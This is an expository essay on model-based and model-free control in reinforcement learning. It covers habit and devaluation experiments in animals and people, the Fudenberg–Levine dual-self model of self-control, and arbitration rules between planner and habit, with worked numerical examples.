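# Model-based and model-free control in reinforcement learners as a conflict between two selves

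## Planning and habit in a reinforcement learner

Model-based and model-free control are two ways a learning agent can choose what to do. Under model-based control, the agent uses a model of its surroundings to predict what each available action would lead to, and takes the one with the best consequences. Under model-free control, it keeps a score for each action, built up from the rewards that followed that action in the past, and takes the action with the highest score without predicting what it would lead to. The terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent (a program, an animal, a person) can learn from reward to act well. Neuroscientists have since applied them to an older distinction in psychology between deliberate action and habit. Economists make a similar division between a far-sighted planner and a short-sighted doer who compete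 for control of one person.

Here, "the planner" means the part of an agent that computes the value of actions from a model, and "the habit" means the part that chooses actions by their stored values, without using a model.

### States, rewards and the return

In their review *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, Dolan and Dayan (2013) list four ingredients of a reinforcement-learning problem: states, actions, transitions and utilities. States are the situations the agent can be in, and each state has its own available actions. When the agent acts, a transition leads from one state to another, perhaps by chance. Utilities, usually called rewards, are the immediate worth of what the agent meets in a state. They depend on the agent's condition; water, for example, is worth more to a thirsty animal.

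An action can matter long after the agent takes it, so the immediate reward is a poor guide to choice. The quantity that counts is the return, the sum of present and future rewards with later ones discounted:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward that follows the present action, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its weight that a reward keeps with each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps late counts for 8.1. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward affects the choice. A "short-sighted" agent is one with a low γ.

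### Two ways to value an action

The value of an action a in a state s, written Q(s, a), is the return that the agent can expect if it takes a now and chooses as well as possible afterwards. A planner computes this number from two things it has learned about the world: T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s′), the reward on reaching s′. The formula is

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × [R(s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

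where the sum runs over every state s′ that might come next and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. At the end of the task nothing follows, and the second term in the bracket drops out. Since Q appears on both sides, the planner has to unfold the formula step by step, through the states that might follow and then the states that might follow those. Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, the 2005 paper that tied planning and habit in animals to these two families of algorithm, use a version without discounting, in which reward comes only at the end of a trial. They call the procedure tree search. The tree grows fast: two actions per step and ten steps to go already make 1,024 sequences.

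A habit avoids the search by storing the answer. Its cached value, written Q̂(s, a), is a single number, the current estimate of an action's long-run reward. After each action the agent compares what happened with what the number predicted, and the difference is the prediction error:

δ = r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) − Q̂(s, a)

The agent then moves the cached value some way towards the outcome:

new Q̂(s, a) = old Q̂(s, a) + αδ

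The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the error moves the old value. Berwian, Hitchock and colleagues (2025), in *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy*, write the rule in its simplest form, for a stimulus with a single consequence, where the error is just the reward minus the old value. The middle term of the longer formula accounts for all later rewards. Ideally the agent would wait for those rewards and compare their total with its prediction, but that could take forever. Instead, it uses the cached value of the next state as an estimate of them, which is called bootstrapping.

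Consider an agent in a box with one lever, A. It can press the lever for food worth 10 or wait for something worth 6. Either choice ends the trial, and both rewards come at the same time, so γ has no effect. Suppose the cached value of pressing starts at 0 and α is 0.25. The first press produces an error of 10 and raises the cached value to 2.5. The second raises it to about 4.4, the third to 5.8, and after twenty presses it is 9.97. The cached value of waiting climbs to 6 in the same way. Planning and habit now both favor pressing.

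The experimenter then devalues the food, making it less valuable after training to test whether the agent still works for it. The agent encounters the spoiled food away from the lever and finds it worth only 2. The planner's model links the lever to that food, so the planner lowers the value of pressing to 2 and ranks waiting, which is worth 6, first. The cached values are still 10 for pressing and 6 for waiting, because they change only when the agent presses and a prediction error results, and it has not pressed since the food went bad. Drummond and Niv, in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, an introduction to the subject, point out that the habit system could not correct its value from the new information about the food alone, because a cached value is a total and the agent has kept no record of its parts. Under habitual control, the agent therefore presses and gets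 2 when it could have had 6.

Further experience would correct this. The first press for bad food gives an error of −8 and lowers the cached value to 8. The next press lowers it to 6.5, and the third to about 5.4, so that waiting now ranks first under habit as well. From the change in the world until that third press, planning and habit lead to different choices, and the agent needs an arbitration rule to determine which one controls its action.

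### The devaluation experiments

The lever example simplifies an experiment that psychologists have run on rats since the early 1980s. They meant it to settle an argument from the first half of the twentieth century. Edward Thorndike held that reward strengthens a link between a stimulus and a response, and that the reward itself is not part of what the animal learns. Edward Tolman held that animals learn what leads to what, in something like a map. Some of Tolman's best evidence came from latent learning, in which rats that had wandered through a maze without reward later learned the way to food faster than rats new to the maze. The devaluation experiment tests the same disagreement with a lever, which gives the experimenter much better control over what the animal sees and does.

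Hungry rats first learn to press a lever for food, some briefly and others for much longer (Drummond and Niv give four and fifteen daily sessions as examples). The experimenters then reduce the food's value away from the lever, either by letting the rats eat their fill of it or by following a meal with lithium chloride, which makes them ill. Finally, the rats return to the lever, which now delivers nothing. If it delivered food, a rat could learn the food's new value by pressing and eating, and the test would no longer separate stored values from computed ones. Unrewarded presses also lower a stored value, but they lower it just as much in the comparison rats, whose food has kept its value.

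*Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes an early study by the psychologist C. D. Adams in which rats were trained to press a lever for food that later made them ill. After the illness, moderately trained rats stopped pressing the lever, while extensively trained rats kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. The moderately trained rats thus behaved like the planner in the example, and the extensively trained rats behaved like the habit.

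Behaviour alone cannot show whether practice changes a single system or shifts control from one system to another, but lesion studies provide some evidence. Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004), in *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, damaged the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the forebrain, in one group of rats and gave a control group sham surgery. Both groups learned to press a lever for sucrose on interval schedules, which reward a press only after some time has passed and are known to produce habits. After the devaluation, both groups reduced their sucrose drinking by similar amounts, so the treatment had worked equally well on each. The control rats still kept pressing the lever, while the rats with lesions refrained. A second experiment added rats with damage to the neighbouring dorsomedial striatum, and these did not show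 this effect. Faure, Haberland and colleagues (2005), in *Lesion to the Nigrostriatal Dopamine System Disrupts Stimulus-Response Habit Formation*, disrupted habits by damaging the dopamine supply to the striatum. That fits the theory well, since much evidence suggests that bursts of dopamine carry the prediction error.

Damage to the prefrontal cortex can shift behaviour towards habit or towards planning, depending on its location. Rats with lesions of the prelimbic area keep pressing for devalued food even after moderate training, when intact rats stop. After overtraining, intact rats keep pressing, but rats with lesions of the infralimbic area, just below the prelimbic, stop. Dolan and Dayan take this double dissociation as strong evidence for two systems. Each can control the animal's behaviour when the other is disabled, which would be hard to explain if habit were just careless planning.

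Recent work found the same pattern in another species, using a reversible method. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) gave mice either two or seven days on their final training schedule, then let them drink their fill of one flavour of a liquid food before the test. Mice trained for two days pressed less if that was the flavour they had worked for, but the overtrained mice, which had seven days, did not. The researchers also reversed the rule, so that food came every 20 seconds unless the mouse pressed, which restarted the 20-second wait. Overtrained mice pressed more than the others and so earned less food. When the researchers chemically silenced the dorsolateral striatum in overtrained mice, the mice became sensitive to both changes again.

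Practice does not always produce a habit, however. Rats that choose between two actions that earn different foods stay sensitive to devaluation through long training. An action's position in a sequence also affects whether it becomes habitual. Drummond and Niv describe an experiment in which hungry rats learned to press a lever and then pull a chain for food. When tested full, they pressed the lever about as readily as before but pulled the chain much less. Within a few seconds, the same rat acted as if from habit and then like a planner.

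The effect of overtraining is much less reliable in people. A 2009 study found it when comparing three days of training with one. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) then reported five failures to induce habits experimentally. In three preregistered experiments reported in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, people with three days of overtraining adapted to a reversed rule as fully as people with less. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) replaced food with money, so that the devalued outcome meant losing money, and again found no effect of training among 107 students. Most participants stopped responding for the devalued outcome. Those who continued tended to be people for whom the devaluation had not properly worked, and the same was true in the data of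 two earlier teams that had interpreted such persistence as habit.

This last finding affects how to read any devaluation test, because an agent that still wants the outcome will keep working for it, and its behaviour can be mistaken for a habit. Yin and colleagues guarded against this mistake by measuring how much sucrose their rats drank, but many human studies have had weaker checks. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspect that people usually suppress their habits when they have time to think, and they cite experiments in which habitual responses appeared once participants had to answer very quickly. These results do not undermine the distinction between the two algorithms, but the evidence that repetition alone shifts control to the habit comes mainly from rats and mice.

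### Cached values and the long run

A cached value estimates the return, which includes later rewards, so a habit need not be short-sighted. The formulas therefore do not support reading the overtrained rat as impatient or impulsive.

Habit can favor a larger, later reward over a smaller, immediate one, as a two-step task shows. Pressing a lever yields nothing by itself, but lets the agent open a food tray at the next step and collect food worth 10. A different action gives 3 at once and ends the trial. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, then with practice the cached value of opening the tray approaches 10, and the cached value of pressing approaches 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. An agent acting from habit therefore presses the lever instead of taking the immediate 3, just as a planner with the same γ would. Even if the delay were nine steps, the first action in the sequence would be worth about 3.9, still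 more than the immediate 3.

While it is still learning, a habitual agent can be mistaken for a short-sighted one. On the first trial, the press leads to a tray whose cached value is still 0, so the cached value of the press does not rise. The value of the food reaches the press only on later trials, through the cached value of the tray. With α = 0.25 and the immediate reward already cached at 3, the cached value of the press exceeds 3 on the fifth trial. Until then, the habitual agent would always choose the smaller, sooner reward. An agent with γ = 0 would keep choosing it however much experience it had.

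The mistake with the devalued food has yet another cause, which is that the habit relies on the number 10 after it is out of date. No degree of impatience could explain the mistake, because the food and the alternative in the lever example arrive at the same moment. Daw and colleagues conclude more generally that the two controllers pursue "identical rational ends", and that the habit sometimes serves those ends better because it requires so little computation. They contrast this with a view they find in economics, that impulsive or emotional influences interfere with a more rational controller. Gershman and colleagues add that for the habit to serve those ends better, the agent must have had enough experience and the relevant parts of the world must not have changed since.

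The economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine model self-control as a game between a patient long-run self and a short-run self that cares only about the present. Is the division between planner and habit an example of that conflict, even though a habit can give future rewards as much weight as the planner does? When would a planner that foresees its own habits benefit from making some actions unavailable to them?

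## The Fudenberg–Levine model of a long-run and a short-run self

Fudenberg and Levine built on an older model that divides a person into a planner and a doer. *A Review of Economic Dual-Self Modelling* (Embrey, 2019) credits *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Thaler and Shefrin, 1981) with the first economic model of this kind. In a 1978 working paper with the same title, Shefrin and Thaler gave each period its own doer, which controls how much the person consumes in that period and cares only about that period. A single planner weighs the satisfactions of all the doers against one another. This planner is a patient set of preferences, whereas the model-based planner of the previous section is a way of computing values. From here on, "long-run self" refers to the patient planner.

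Shefrin and Thaler wanted to explain why people restrict their own choices. In standard consumer theory, nobody can gain by having fewer options. Yet many people saved for the holidays in Christmas clubs, which for many years paid no interest and seemed worse in every respect than an ordinary savings account. Shefrin and Thaler argued that savers valued the clubs as a means of self-control. They compared a person who saves this way to an organization whose managers set rules because the employees have interests of their own.

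### What happens in one period

Thaler and Shefrin modeled only consumption and saving. Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, extended the idea to decision problems in general and specified the cost of self-control. Their model is a game between one long-run self, who is present throughout, and a sequence of short-run selves, who each act in a single period. Both kinds of self have the same preferences over present outcomes and differ only in how they weigh the future. The long-run self discounts it by a factor γ per period, while the short-run self ignores it (γ = 0).

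Consider a choice between cake, which gives a utility of 4 now, and fruit salad, which gives 2. The later consequences, already discounted, are worth 1 for the cake and 6 for the fruit salad. The long-run self therefore values the cake at 5 and the fruit salad at 8, but the short-run self compares only the immediate utilities of 4 and 2.

Each period has two phases. In the first, the long-run self can alter the short-run self's utilities, but doing so reduces the utility of both. It might lower the utility of the fruit from 2 to 0 and that of the cake from 4 to just below 0. In the second phase, the short-run self takes the option it now prefers, the fruit. The long-run self gets 0 + 6 = 6, which is 2 less than the fruit would have given it without the intervention. This difference is the control cost. The long-run self is still better off than if the short-run self had taken the cake, which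 would have given it 5.

Only the short-run self acts on the world. The long-run self influences events only by changing what the short-run self wants, and it has to do this again in every period. In this version of the model, exercising self-control today does not make it easier or harder tomorrow.

### From a game to a single optimization

Fudenberg and Levine make four main assumptions about the long-run self's interventions:

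- Self-control is costly. Any intervention lowers the utility of whatever the short-run self then does.
- Self-control is unlimited. For every available action, some intervention would lead the short-run self to choose it.
- Utility is continuous. Small changes in the intervention or the action produce only small changes in utility.
- Ties are cheap to break. When the short-run self is indifferent between actions, the long-run self can tip the choice at negligible cost.

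They also require that utility not grow so fast that the discounted sum becomes infinite. Under these conditions they prove that the game has the same solutions as a problem with one decision-maker, who chooses actions to maximize the expected value of

[u(s₀, a₀) − C(s₀, a₀)] + γ[u(s₁, a₁) − C(s₁, a₁)] + γ²[u(s₂, a₂) − C(s₂, a₂)] + …

Here u(s, a) is the present utility of action a in state s when the long-run self does not intervene, and C(s, a) is the control cost of getting the short-run self to take that action.

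The proof relies on the short-run self playing only once and ignoring the future, which makes its response to any intervention easy to predict. The long-run self can therefore pick the action it wants and look for the intervention that produces it with the smallest loss of utility. That loss is C(s, a). Conversely, suppose some plan of actions did better than a supposed equilibrium of the game. The long-run self could then come as close as it liked to that plan by making each desired action the short-run self's favorite, so the supposed equilibrium would not be an equilibrium.

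A further assumption is that C depends only on the best present utility available and the present utility actually chosen. In the simplest case it is proportional to the gap between them:

C(s, a) = κ × [max u(s, a′) − u(s, a)]

The dessert example had κ = 1. With κ = 2, choosing the fruit would have a self-control cost of 4 and leave the long-run self with 8 − 4 = 4. The long-run self would then do better to let the short-run self have the cake, which gives the long-run self 5. The two options are equally good at κ = 1.5.

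Reducing the game to one optimization makes the model easier to use than its main rival in economics, quasi-hyperbolic discounting. In that model a person has a different self in each period, and each self applies an extra discount to everything after the present. Each self's best choice depends on what it expects later selves to do, and several sets of expectations can be self-fulfilling. In the saving problem below, for example, the quasi-hyperbolic model typically has several equilibria, whereas the dual-self model has one solution.

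### Waiting and saving

The first test of such a model is whether it can explain a familiar inconsistency. Some people take a smaller reward today over a larger one tomorrow, but prefer the larger one when both are delayed by a year. Suppose a person can have one extra unit of consumption now or two next period, cannot save, and values each unit at 1. Let γ = 0.9 and κ = 1. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, minus a control cost of 1 for the unit forgone, for a total of 0.8. Taking one unit now is worth 1, so she takes it.

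If both rewards come one period later and she decides today, neither option affects present consumption, so the short-run self is indifferent and the control cost is zero. One unit next period is worth 0.9, and two units the period after are worth 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, so she chooses the two units. In general, she prefers the two units in the advance choice whenever γ is above 0.5, but in the immediate choice only if κ is less than 2γ − 1, which is 0.8 here. The long-run self discounts at the same constant rate in both choices, so the reversal comes entirely from the control cost.

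Saving is a harder problem because the temptation returns in every period. Suppose that a person starts a period with wealth w, saves a fraction x of it and consumes the rest, and that the utility of consumption is its logarithm. The savings earn a fixed return and become next period's wealth. The short-run self would like to spend everything, which would give it log w. It actually gets log((1 − x)w), so the control cost is

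κ × [log w − log((1 − x)w)] = −κ log(1 − x)

Present utility net of this cost is log w + (1 + κ) log(1 − x). Self-control thus has the same effect on the decision as giving extra weight to the pain of saving. Since the best plan saves the same fraction in every period, it is enough to add up the discounted utilities for a constant x. Leaving out terms that do not depend on x, the sum is

(1 + κ) log(1 − x) / (1 − γ) + γ log x / (1 − γ)²

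The second term is the benefit of having more wealth in all later periods. Setting the derivative to zero gives the savings rate

x = γ / (1 + κ(1 − γ))

Without a control cost, a person with γ = 0.9 saves 90% of her wealth each period. With κ = 1 she saves 0.9/1.1, or about 82%, and with κ = 5 she saves 60%. An observer who saw only her saving could mistake her for a less patient person, since someone with γ ≈ 0.82 and no control cost would save the same share as she does with κ = 1.

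### The bank and the nightclub

The person who preferred two units to one when both lay in the future would change her mind if she could reconsider once the single unit was immediately available. She therefore gains from making the early decision binding. This is called commitment, and it means removing actions from a later menu (the set of actions then available) to change what she will do or how much utility she will lose by doing it.

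Fudenberg and Levine illustrate commitment by dividing each period of the saving problem into two parts. The person first visits a bank, where she decides how much cash to take but cannot consume anything, and then a nightclub, where she can spend only that cash. At the bank, the short-run self has nothing to gain from any decision, so the long-run self can decide without exercising self-control. With γ = 0.9, it takes 10% of the wealth. At the nightclub, the short-run self spends all of this cash, as the long-run self intended, so no self-control is needed there either. The savings rate is back at 90%, whatever the value of κ.

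With γ = 0.9 and κ = 1, the formulas imply that a saver without the bank would need about seven times as much initial wealth to be as well off as a saver with it. Almost nine-tenths of the difference comes from the control cost that the saver with the bank avoids, and only a small part from her higher savings rate, so commitment would be valuable to her even if it left her saving unchanged.

Commitment works less well when something unexpected happens, such as winning money at the nightclub. If the winnings are no more than κ times the cash she brought, she spends them all, because saving any of them would take more self-control than it is worth. With κ = 1 and $300 in her pocket, she would spend all of any winnings up to $300. If she had received the same money at the bank, she would have saved 90% of it.

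Fudenberg and Levine use this difference to explain a puzzle about risk that the economist Matthew Rabin described. Many people refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105. If they weighed bets against their lifetime wealth and refused this one at every level of wealth up to $350,000, they would also have to refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or winning over $600,000, which hardly anyone would refuse. In the model, people weigh small bets against the cash in their pockets and large ones against their wealth. Someone with logarithmic utility who has less than $2,100 in cash and would spend any winnings at once refuses the first bet, but she accepts the second if she has moderate wealth.

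This success does not favor the dual-self model over quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Fudenberg and Levine acknowledge that quasi-hyperbolic discounting makes the same predictions once it includes a bank. They do distinguish their account from the simpler explanation that people carry little cash for fear of theft. Fear of theft would give people no reason to treat a surprise gain at the nightclub differently from one at the bank.

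Few people ration their cash in this way. Fudenberg and Levine (2011), in *Risk, Delay, and Convex Self-Control Costs*, therefore reinterpret pocket cash as the amount that the short-run self feels entitled to spend, which may be just a mental rule such as "$100 at the nightclub". This makes the model more widely applicable but harder to test, since researchers cannot observe a mental budget and have to infer it from what people spend.

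### Preferences over menus

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer derived a similar cost of self-control without assuming two selves. They considered one person who ranks menus before choosing from them, and asked which rankings would reveal temptation. Under their central axiom, set-betweenness, a person who likes menu A at least as much as menu B ranks the menu that combines them no higher than A and no lower than B.

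The dessert example has this pattern. With κ = 1, a menu with only fruit is worth 8 and a menu with only cake is worth 5. A menu with both is worth 6, because the person chooses the fruit but has to resist the cake. With κ = 2 she would choose the cake, and the combined menu would be worth 5, the same as cake alone. In standard theory the combined menu would always be worth 8, since an option she does not choose would not lower the menu's value.

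Fudenberg and Levine prove that their model satisfies set-betweenness whenever the control cost depends only on the best available and the chosen present utility, rising with the first and falling with the second. The cost need not be linear, but the long-run self has to know what will tempt the short-run self. Someone who does not know whether she will crave chocolate or potato chips may rank a menu of broccoli, chocolate and chips below both broccoli with chocolate and broccoli with chips. Set-betweenness rules out this ranking because the three-item menu combines the other two.

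With a linear cost, the model satisfies the rest of Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms. One of these is independence, which requires a person who prefers menu A to menu B to also prefer a lottery between A and a third menu to a lottery with the same probabilities between B and that third menu. Experiments on self-control under mental strain led Fudenberg and Levine to think that this axiom was too strong.

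### Cognitive load and convex costs

An experiment by Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin suggests that remembering a longer number makes real cake harder to resist. People memorized a two-digit or seven-digit number, then walked to a table and chose between chocolate cake and fruit salad. When the actual desserts were on the table, 63% of those remembering seven digits chose cake, against 41% of those remembering two. When photographs replaced the desserts, the figures were 45% and 42%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

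A linear cost can account for these results if κ rises with the memory load. Fudenberg and Levine concede this, but find it an unsatisfactory explanation. If remembering digits raises the cost of further self-control by using up a mental resource, self-control that draws on the same resource should raise it too. The cost should then be convex, meaning that each additional unit of temptation costs more to resist than the one before. They support this with psychological research that treats self-control as a limited resource. The dessert experiment alone is not enough to tell the two forms apart, because it never varied how much temptation people had to resist.

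Adding a third option to a menu can distinguish a quadratic control cost from a linear one. Suppose that broccoli, frozen yogurt and ice cream have present utilities of 0, 2 and 4, and that the long-run self values them at 10, 5 and 0 before any control cost. Let the control cost be the square of the present utility forgone. From a menu of broccoli and yogurt, the person chooses broccoli, since 10 − 4 = 6 is more than 5. When ice cream is added, broccoli is worth 10 − 16 = −6, yogurt 5 − 4 = 1 and ice cream 0, so she chooses yogurt as a compromise. Under a linear cost, adding ice cream would raise the control cost of broccoli and yogurt by the same amount, so her choice between them could not change.

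Convex costs also imply that people resist a temptation more easily when they are unlikely to get it anyway. In their 2011 paper, Fudenberg and Levine apply this to the Allais paradox, in which people choose a safe prize over a larger but riskier one, then switch to the larger prize when the chance of winning either becomes small. The safe prize is then less tempting, so the person can act on her long-run preferences. Neither expected utility theory nor the model with linear costs allows the switch.

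### A less myopic short-run self

If the short-run self lives for exactly one period, the model's predictions depend too much on how long a period is. Suppose a period is a day. Deciding today to refuse tomorrow's cake takes no self-control, but deciding at noon to refuse a cake at one o'clock takes as much self-control as refusing it at the table. If an economist divides the day into hours instead, the decision at noon takes no self-control either, although nothing about the person has changed.

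*Timing and Self-Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2012) removes this problem by letting the short-run self care somewhat about the future. Its discount factor is γμ, where μ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9 and μ = 0.5, the short-run self gives a reward one period away 45% of its weight, while the long-run self gives it 90%. Setting μ to 0 restores the earlier model.

The control cost now depends on forgone value, including future value. Forgone value is the difference between the highest return the short-run self could get, discounted at its own rate, and the highest it could still get after the chosen action. Both returns assume that the long-run self will not interfere later. Refusing a temptation in advance then has a small control cost instead of none. If the control cost of refusing it on the spot is 1, the control cost of a binding refusal is 0.45 one period ahead and about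 0.20 two periods ahead.

Someone with an unopened bottle of wine in the house has to resist it in every period. With the same γ and μ and a linear cost of self-control, the discounted total cost is 5.5 times that of a single decision to give up the wine for good. A person might therefore give up the wine permanently if she could do so in one decision, but drink it if she had to refuse it every day.

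The new version also fits evidence on how people value delayed money. Joel Myerson and Leonard Green asked people how much they would accept now in place of a hypothetical $1,000 later. Fudenberg and Levine calculate that the answers imply an annual interest rate of 132% over the first week, about 43% between six months and a year, and under 7% between ten and twenty-five years. A partly myopic short-run self produces this gradual decline, whereas a fully myopic one would make the rate drop once, after the first period, and then stay constant. The explanation assumes, however, that people treat money as if they could consume it the moment they received it.

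Convex costs of self-control also cause a timing problem in the earlier model, where resisting two cakes at once costs more than resisting them one after the other, however short the interval. The 2012 paper adds a stock of willpower that self-control depletes and that recovers over time, so resisting two temptations in quick succession costs about as much as resisting both at once. If depletion, recovery and the benefit of willpower are all linear, the stock doesn't affect choices, and the simpler model is sufficient.

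### Two selves or two subsystems

Fudenberg and Levine remark in their 2006 paper that the model can equally well describe a single self whose behavior results from the interaction of two subsystems, so these results don't require that a person literally contain two agents. They cite brain-imaging evidence for separate systems but call the model's fit with the brain's structure crude, and say that as economists they care more about whether the model is simple and predicts behavior.

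Both readings require the long-run self to know what will tempt the short-run self and how hard it will be to resist. Embrey reports that other economists have called such complete information "clearly unrealistic". Fudenberg and Levine reply that people have many occasions to learn how impulsive they are, and should be less mistaken about that than about, say, how much they will enjoy a health club they have just joined.

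The short-run self, by contrast, learns nothing in the 2006 model, since its preferences over present outcomes are fixed. Fudenberg and Levine suggest as an extension that it might form its expectations by stimulus-response learning from past experience, and that the long-run self could then train it. Such learning would make the short-run self more like a habit.

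## How control is divided between planner and habit

In the Fudenberg–Levine model, the long-run self intervenes when the benefit exceeds the control cost. An arbitration rule plays a similar role when an agent's planner and habit favor different actions. Neuroscientists have proposed several such rules for animals and people, and engineers who build artificial agents with both controllers must choose one.

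The lever example shows how the rules differ. When the food spoils after twenty presses, the cached value of pressing is still about 10, the planner's value for pressing is 2, and both controllers assign waiting a value of 6. In the published models, the agent chooses partly at random but favours higher-valued actions. The examples below omit the randomness, so the agent always takes the higher-valued action.

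### The less uncertain controller decides

In their 2005 paper, Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain relies on whichever controller is more certain of its estimate. Each controller keeps a probability distribution over what an action's value might be. The mean of the distribution is the controller's estimate, and the variance measures its uncertainty. The agent then acts on

Q(s, a) = the planner's mean, if the planner's variance is smaller than the habit's; otherwise the habit's mean

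and applies this test to each action separately. Uncertainty here means ignorance, not chance. If the agent knows that a lever pays exactly half the time, pressing it is a gamble, but its value is not uncertain.

The two controllers' estimates are uncertain for different reasons. The planner makes better use of limited experience, but searching a large tree requires shortcuts, such as ignoring some branches, and these add error at every step. The habit avoids that error but learns more slowly. The planner's estimates are therefore more certain early in training, and the habit's may become more certain later. Neither set of estimates ever becomes fully certain, because the agent allows for changes in the world and gives old observations less and less weight.

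Suppose that in the lever example search error keeps the planner's variance at 1, while the habit's variance is 4 after three presses and 0.5 after twenty. If the food spoils after three presses, the agent uses the planner's value of 2 and waits. If it spoils after twenty, the agent uses the habit's cached value of 10 and presses. The spoilage does not raise the habit's variance, because the agent has not pressed the lever since the food spoiled.

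Daw and colleagues simulated a rat that has to press a lever and then enter a food tray. After long training, the habit controlled the lever press, but the planner still controlled entering the tray, which is only one step from the food and so needs less search. When the simulated rat had two actions that earned two different foods, it had less experience with each, and the planner kept control of both. The model reproduces two exceptions to habit formation in rats, for actions close to the reward and for choices between different foods.

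For some actions, animals keep working for a devalued food until they have tasted it in its devalued state. The usual explanation is that the planner needs the taste to learn the food's new value. Daw and colleagues suggest instead that tasting makes the planner's estimates more certain, which lets it take over from the habit. Their explanation can be tested, because it predicts that animals with a disabled habit system should stop working for the food without tasting it first.

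### A weighted mixture of the two values

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, used a simpler rule under which neither controller wins outright. The agent acts on an average of the two values:

Q(s, a) = w × planner's value + (1 − w) × cached value

The weight w ranges from 0 (pure habit) to 1 (pure planning). After the food spoils, pressing is worth 2w + 10(1 − w), or 10 − 8w. The agent presses if this value is above 6, which is the case when w is below 0.5. The median weight among the people tested was 0.39, which gives pressing a value of 6.88. An agent with this weight presses once, which lowers the cached value to 8 and the weighted average to 5.66, and then waits. A purely habitual agent would press three times before stopping.

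Averaging the planner's and habit's values can produce different behavior from letting one of them control each action. An agent that averages with w = 0.39 is certain to press on the first occasion. If the habit instead had a 61% chance of controlling each action, the agent would press with 61% probability and otherwise wait.

The researchers estimate w from a person's choices and treat it as constant throughout the experiment. The rule therefore measures the balance between planning and habit but doesn't explain what sets that balance or why practice would change it.

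### Control by recent reliability

Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014), in *Neural computations underlying arbitration between model-based and model-free learning*, let the weight change with each controller's recent record. The habit's record consists of its reward prediction errors. The planner's consists of state prediction errors, which measure how surprising it was that an action led to a particular state. A controller with small recent errors counts as reliable. Kim, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*, give the rule as an equation, here with different letters:

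change in w per unit of time = g(1 − w) − hw

Control moves towards the planner at rate g and back towards the habit at rate h. The more reliable the habit is, the smaller g becomes:

g = A / (1 + exp(Bx))

where x is the habit's reliability and the constants A and B come from fitting the model to behavior. The rate h depends on the planner's reliability. When both rates are steady, w settles at g/(g + h), and the agent behaves like one with a fixed mixture.

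By the twentieth press in the lever example, the habit's errors are tiny. If g is 0.1 and h is 0.3, w is 0.25. After the food spoils, the agent therefore values pressing at 8, and it presses. This produces a prediction error of −8, which worsens the habit's record. The planner's record stays perfect because the press led to the food as expected. If g rises to 0.5, w settles at about 0.63. The agent now values pressing at about 4.3, so it waits. If w had stayed at 0.25, the agent would have valued pressing at 6.5 and pressed again. This rule corrects a mistake faster than a fixed mixture with the same initial weight, but it cannot prevent the first mistake.

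Kool, Cushman and Gershman, in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, note that this rule scores each controller as a whole, whereas the uncertainty rule compares them action by action. A surprise at one lever would therefore reduce the habit's influence at the others too. They also note that the model includes a general bias towards habit, to account for the effort of planning.

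Kim and colleagues tested whether reliability is enough to explain the balance between planning and habit. Their 24 participants made two choices per trial to win colored tokens whose cash values changed every trial. In some blocks an action led to the expected state 90% of the time, and in others only 50%. The second choice had either two or four options. Participants planned more when there were four options, although the researchers had expected the extra work to make them rely more on habit. They did rely more on habit when the task was both complex and unpredictable. A model based on both reliability and complexity explained their choices better than one based on reliability alone. It also better explained activity in a part of the prefrontal cortex that tracks reliability.

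### Planning only when it is worth the cost

A planner that takes too long can cost the agent more than it gains. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, proposed that the agent plans only if

expected gain from knowing the action's true value > average reward per second × seconds needed to plan

The right-hand side is what the agent could have earned by acting on habit in the meantime. The left-hand side comes from the habit's own probability distribution. Knowing an action's true value helps only if it changes the choice, which happens when the action that seemed best turns out to be worse than the second best, or when another action turns out to be better than the one that seemed best.

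Suppose that early in training the habit system values pressing at 7, because pressing is equally likely to be worth 4 or 10. Waiting is worth 6 for certain. If planning showed that pressing was worth 4, the agent would switch to waiting and gain 2. If planning showed that it was worth 10, the agent would press as before and gain nothing. The expected gain from planning is therefore 1. If planning takes two seconds and the agent normally earns 0.3 per second, it forgoes 0.6 by planning, so it plans. If it normally earns 1 per second, it would forgo 2, so it acts on habit.

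After long training, the habit's distribution might run only from 9 to 11. No value in that range would make waiting the better choice, so the expected gain from planning is zero and the agent presses for the spoiled food, however little time planning takes. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge the weakness behind this mistake. If only the planner learns something new, for example from spoken instructions, planning becomes more useful but the calculated gain does not change.

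When two foods are equally valuable, the value distributions for the two actions keep overlapping, so planning remains worthwhile. The model therefore explains why rats with such a choice stay sensitive to devaluation. The uncertainty rule also explains this, but on the grounds that the rats have less experience of each action when they divide it between two.

Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, also weigh costs against benefits, but their agent learns the benefits from experience. It keeps track of the average reward that each controller has earned in the task and plans if

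average reward from planning − average reward from habit > c

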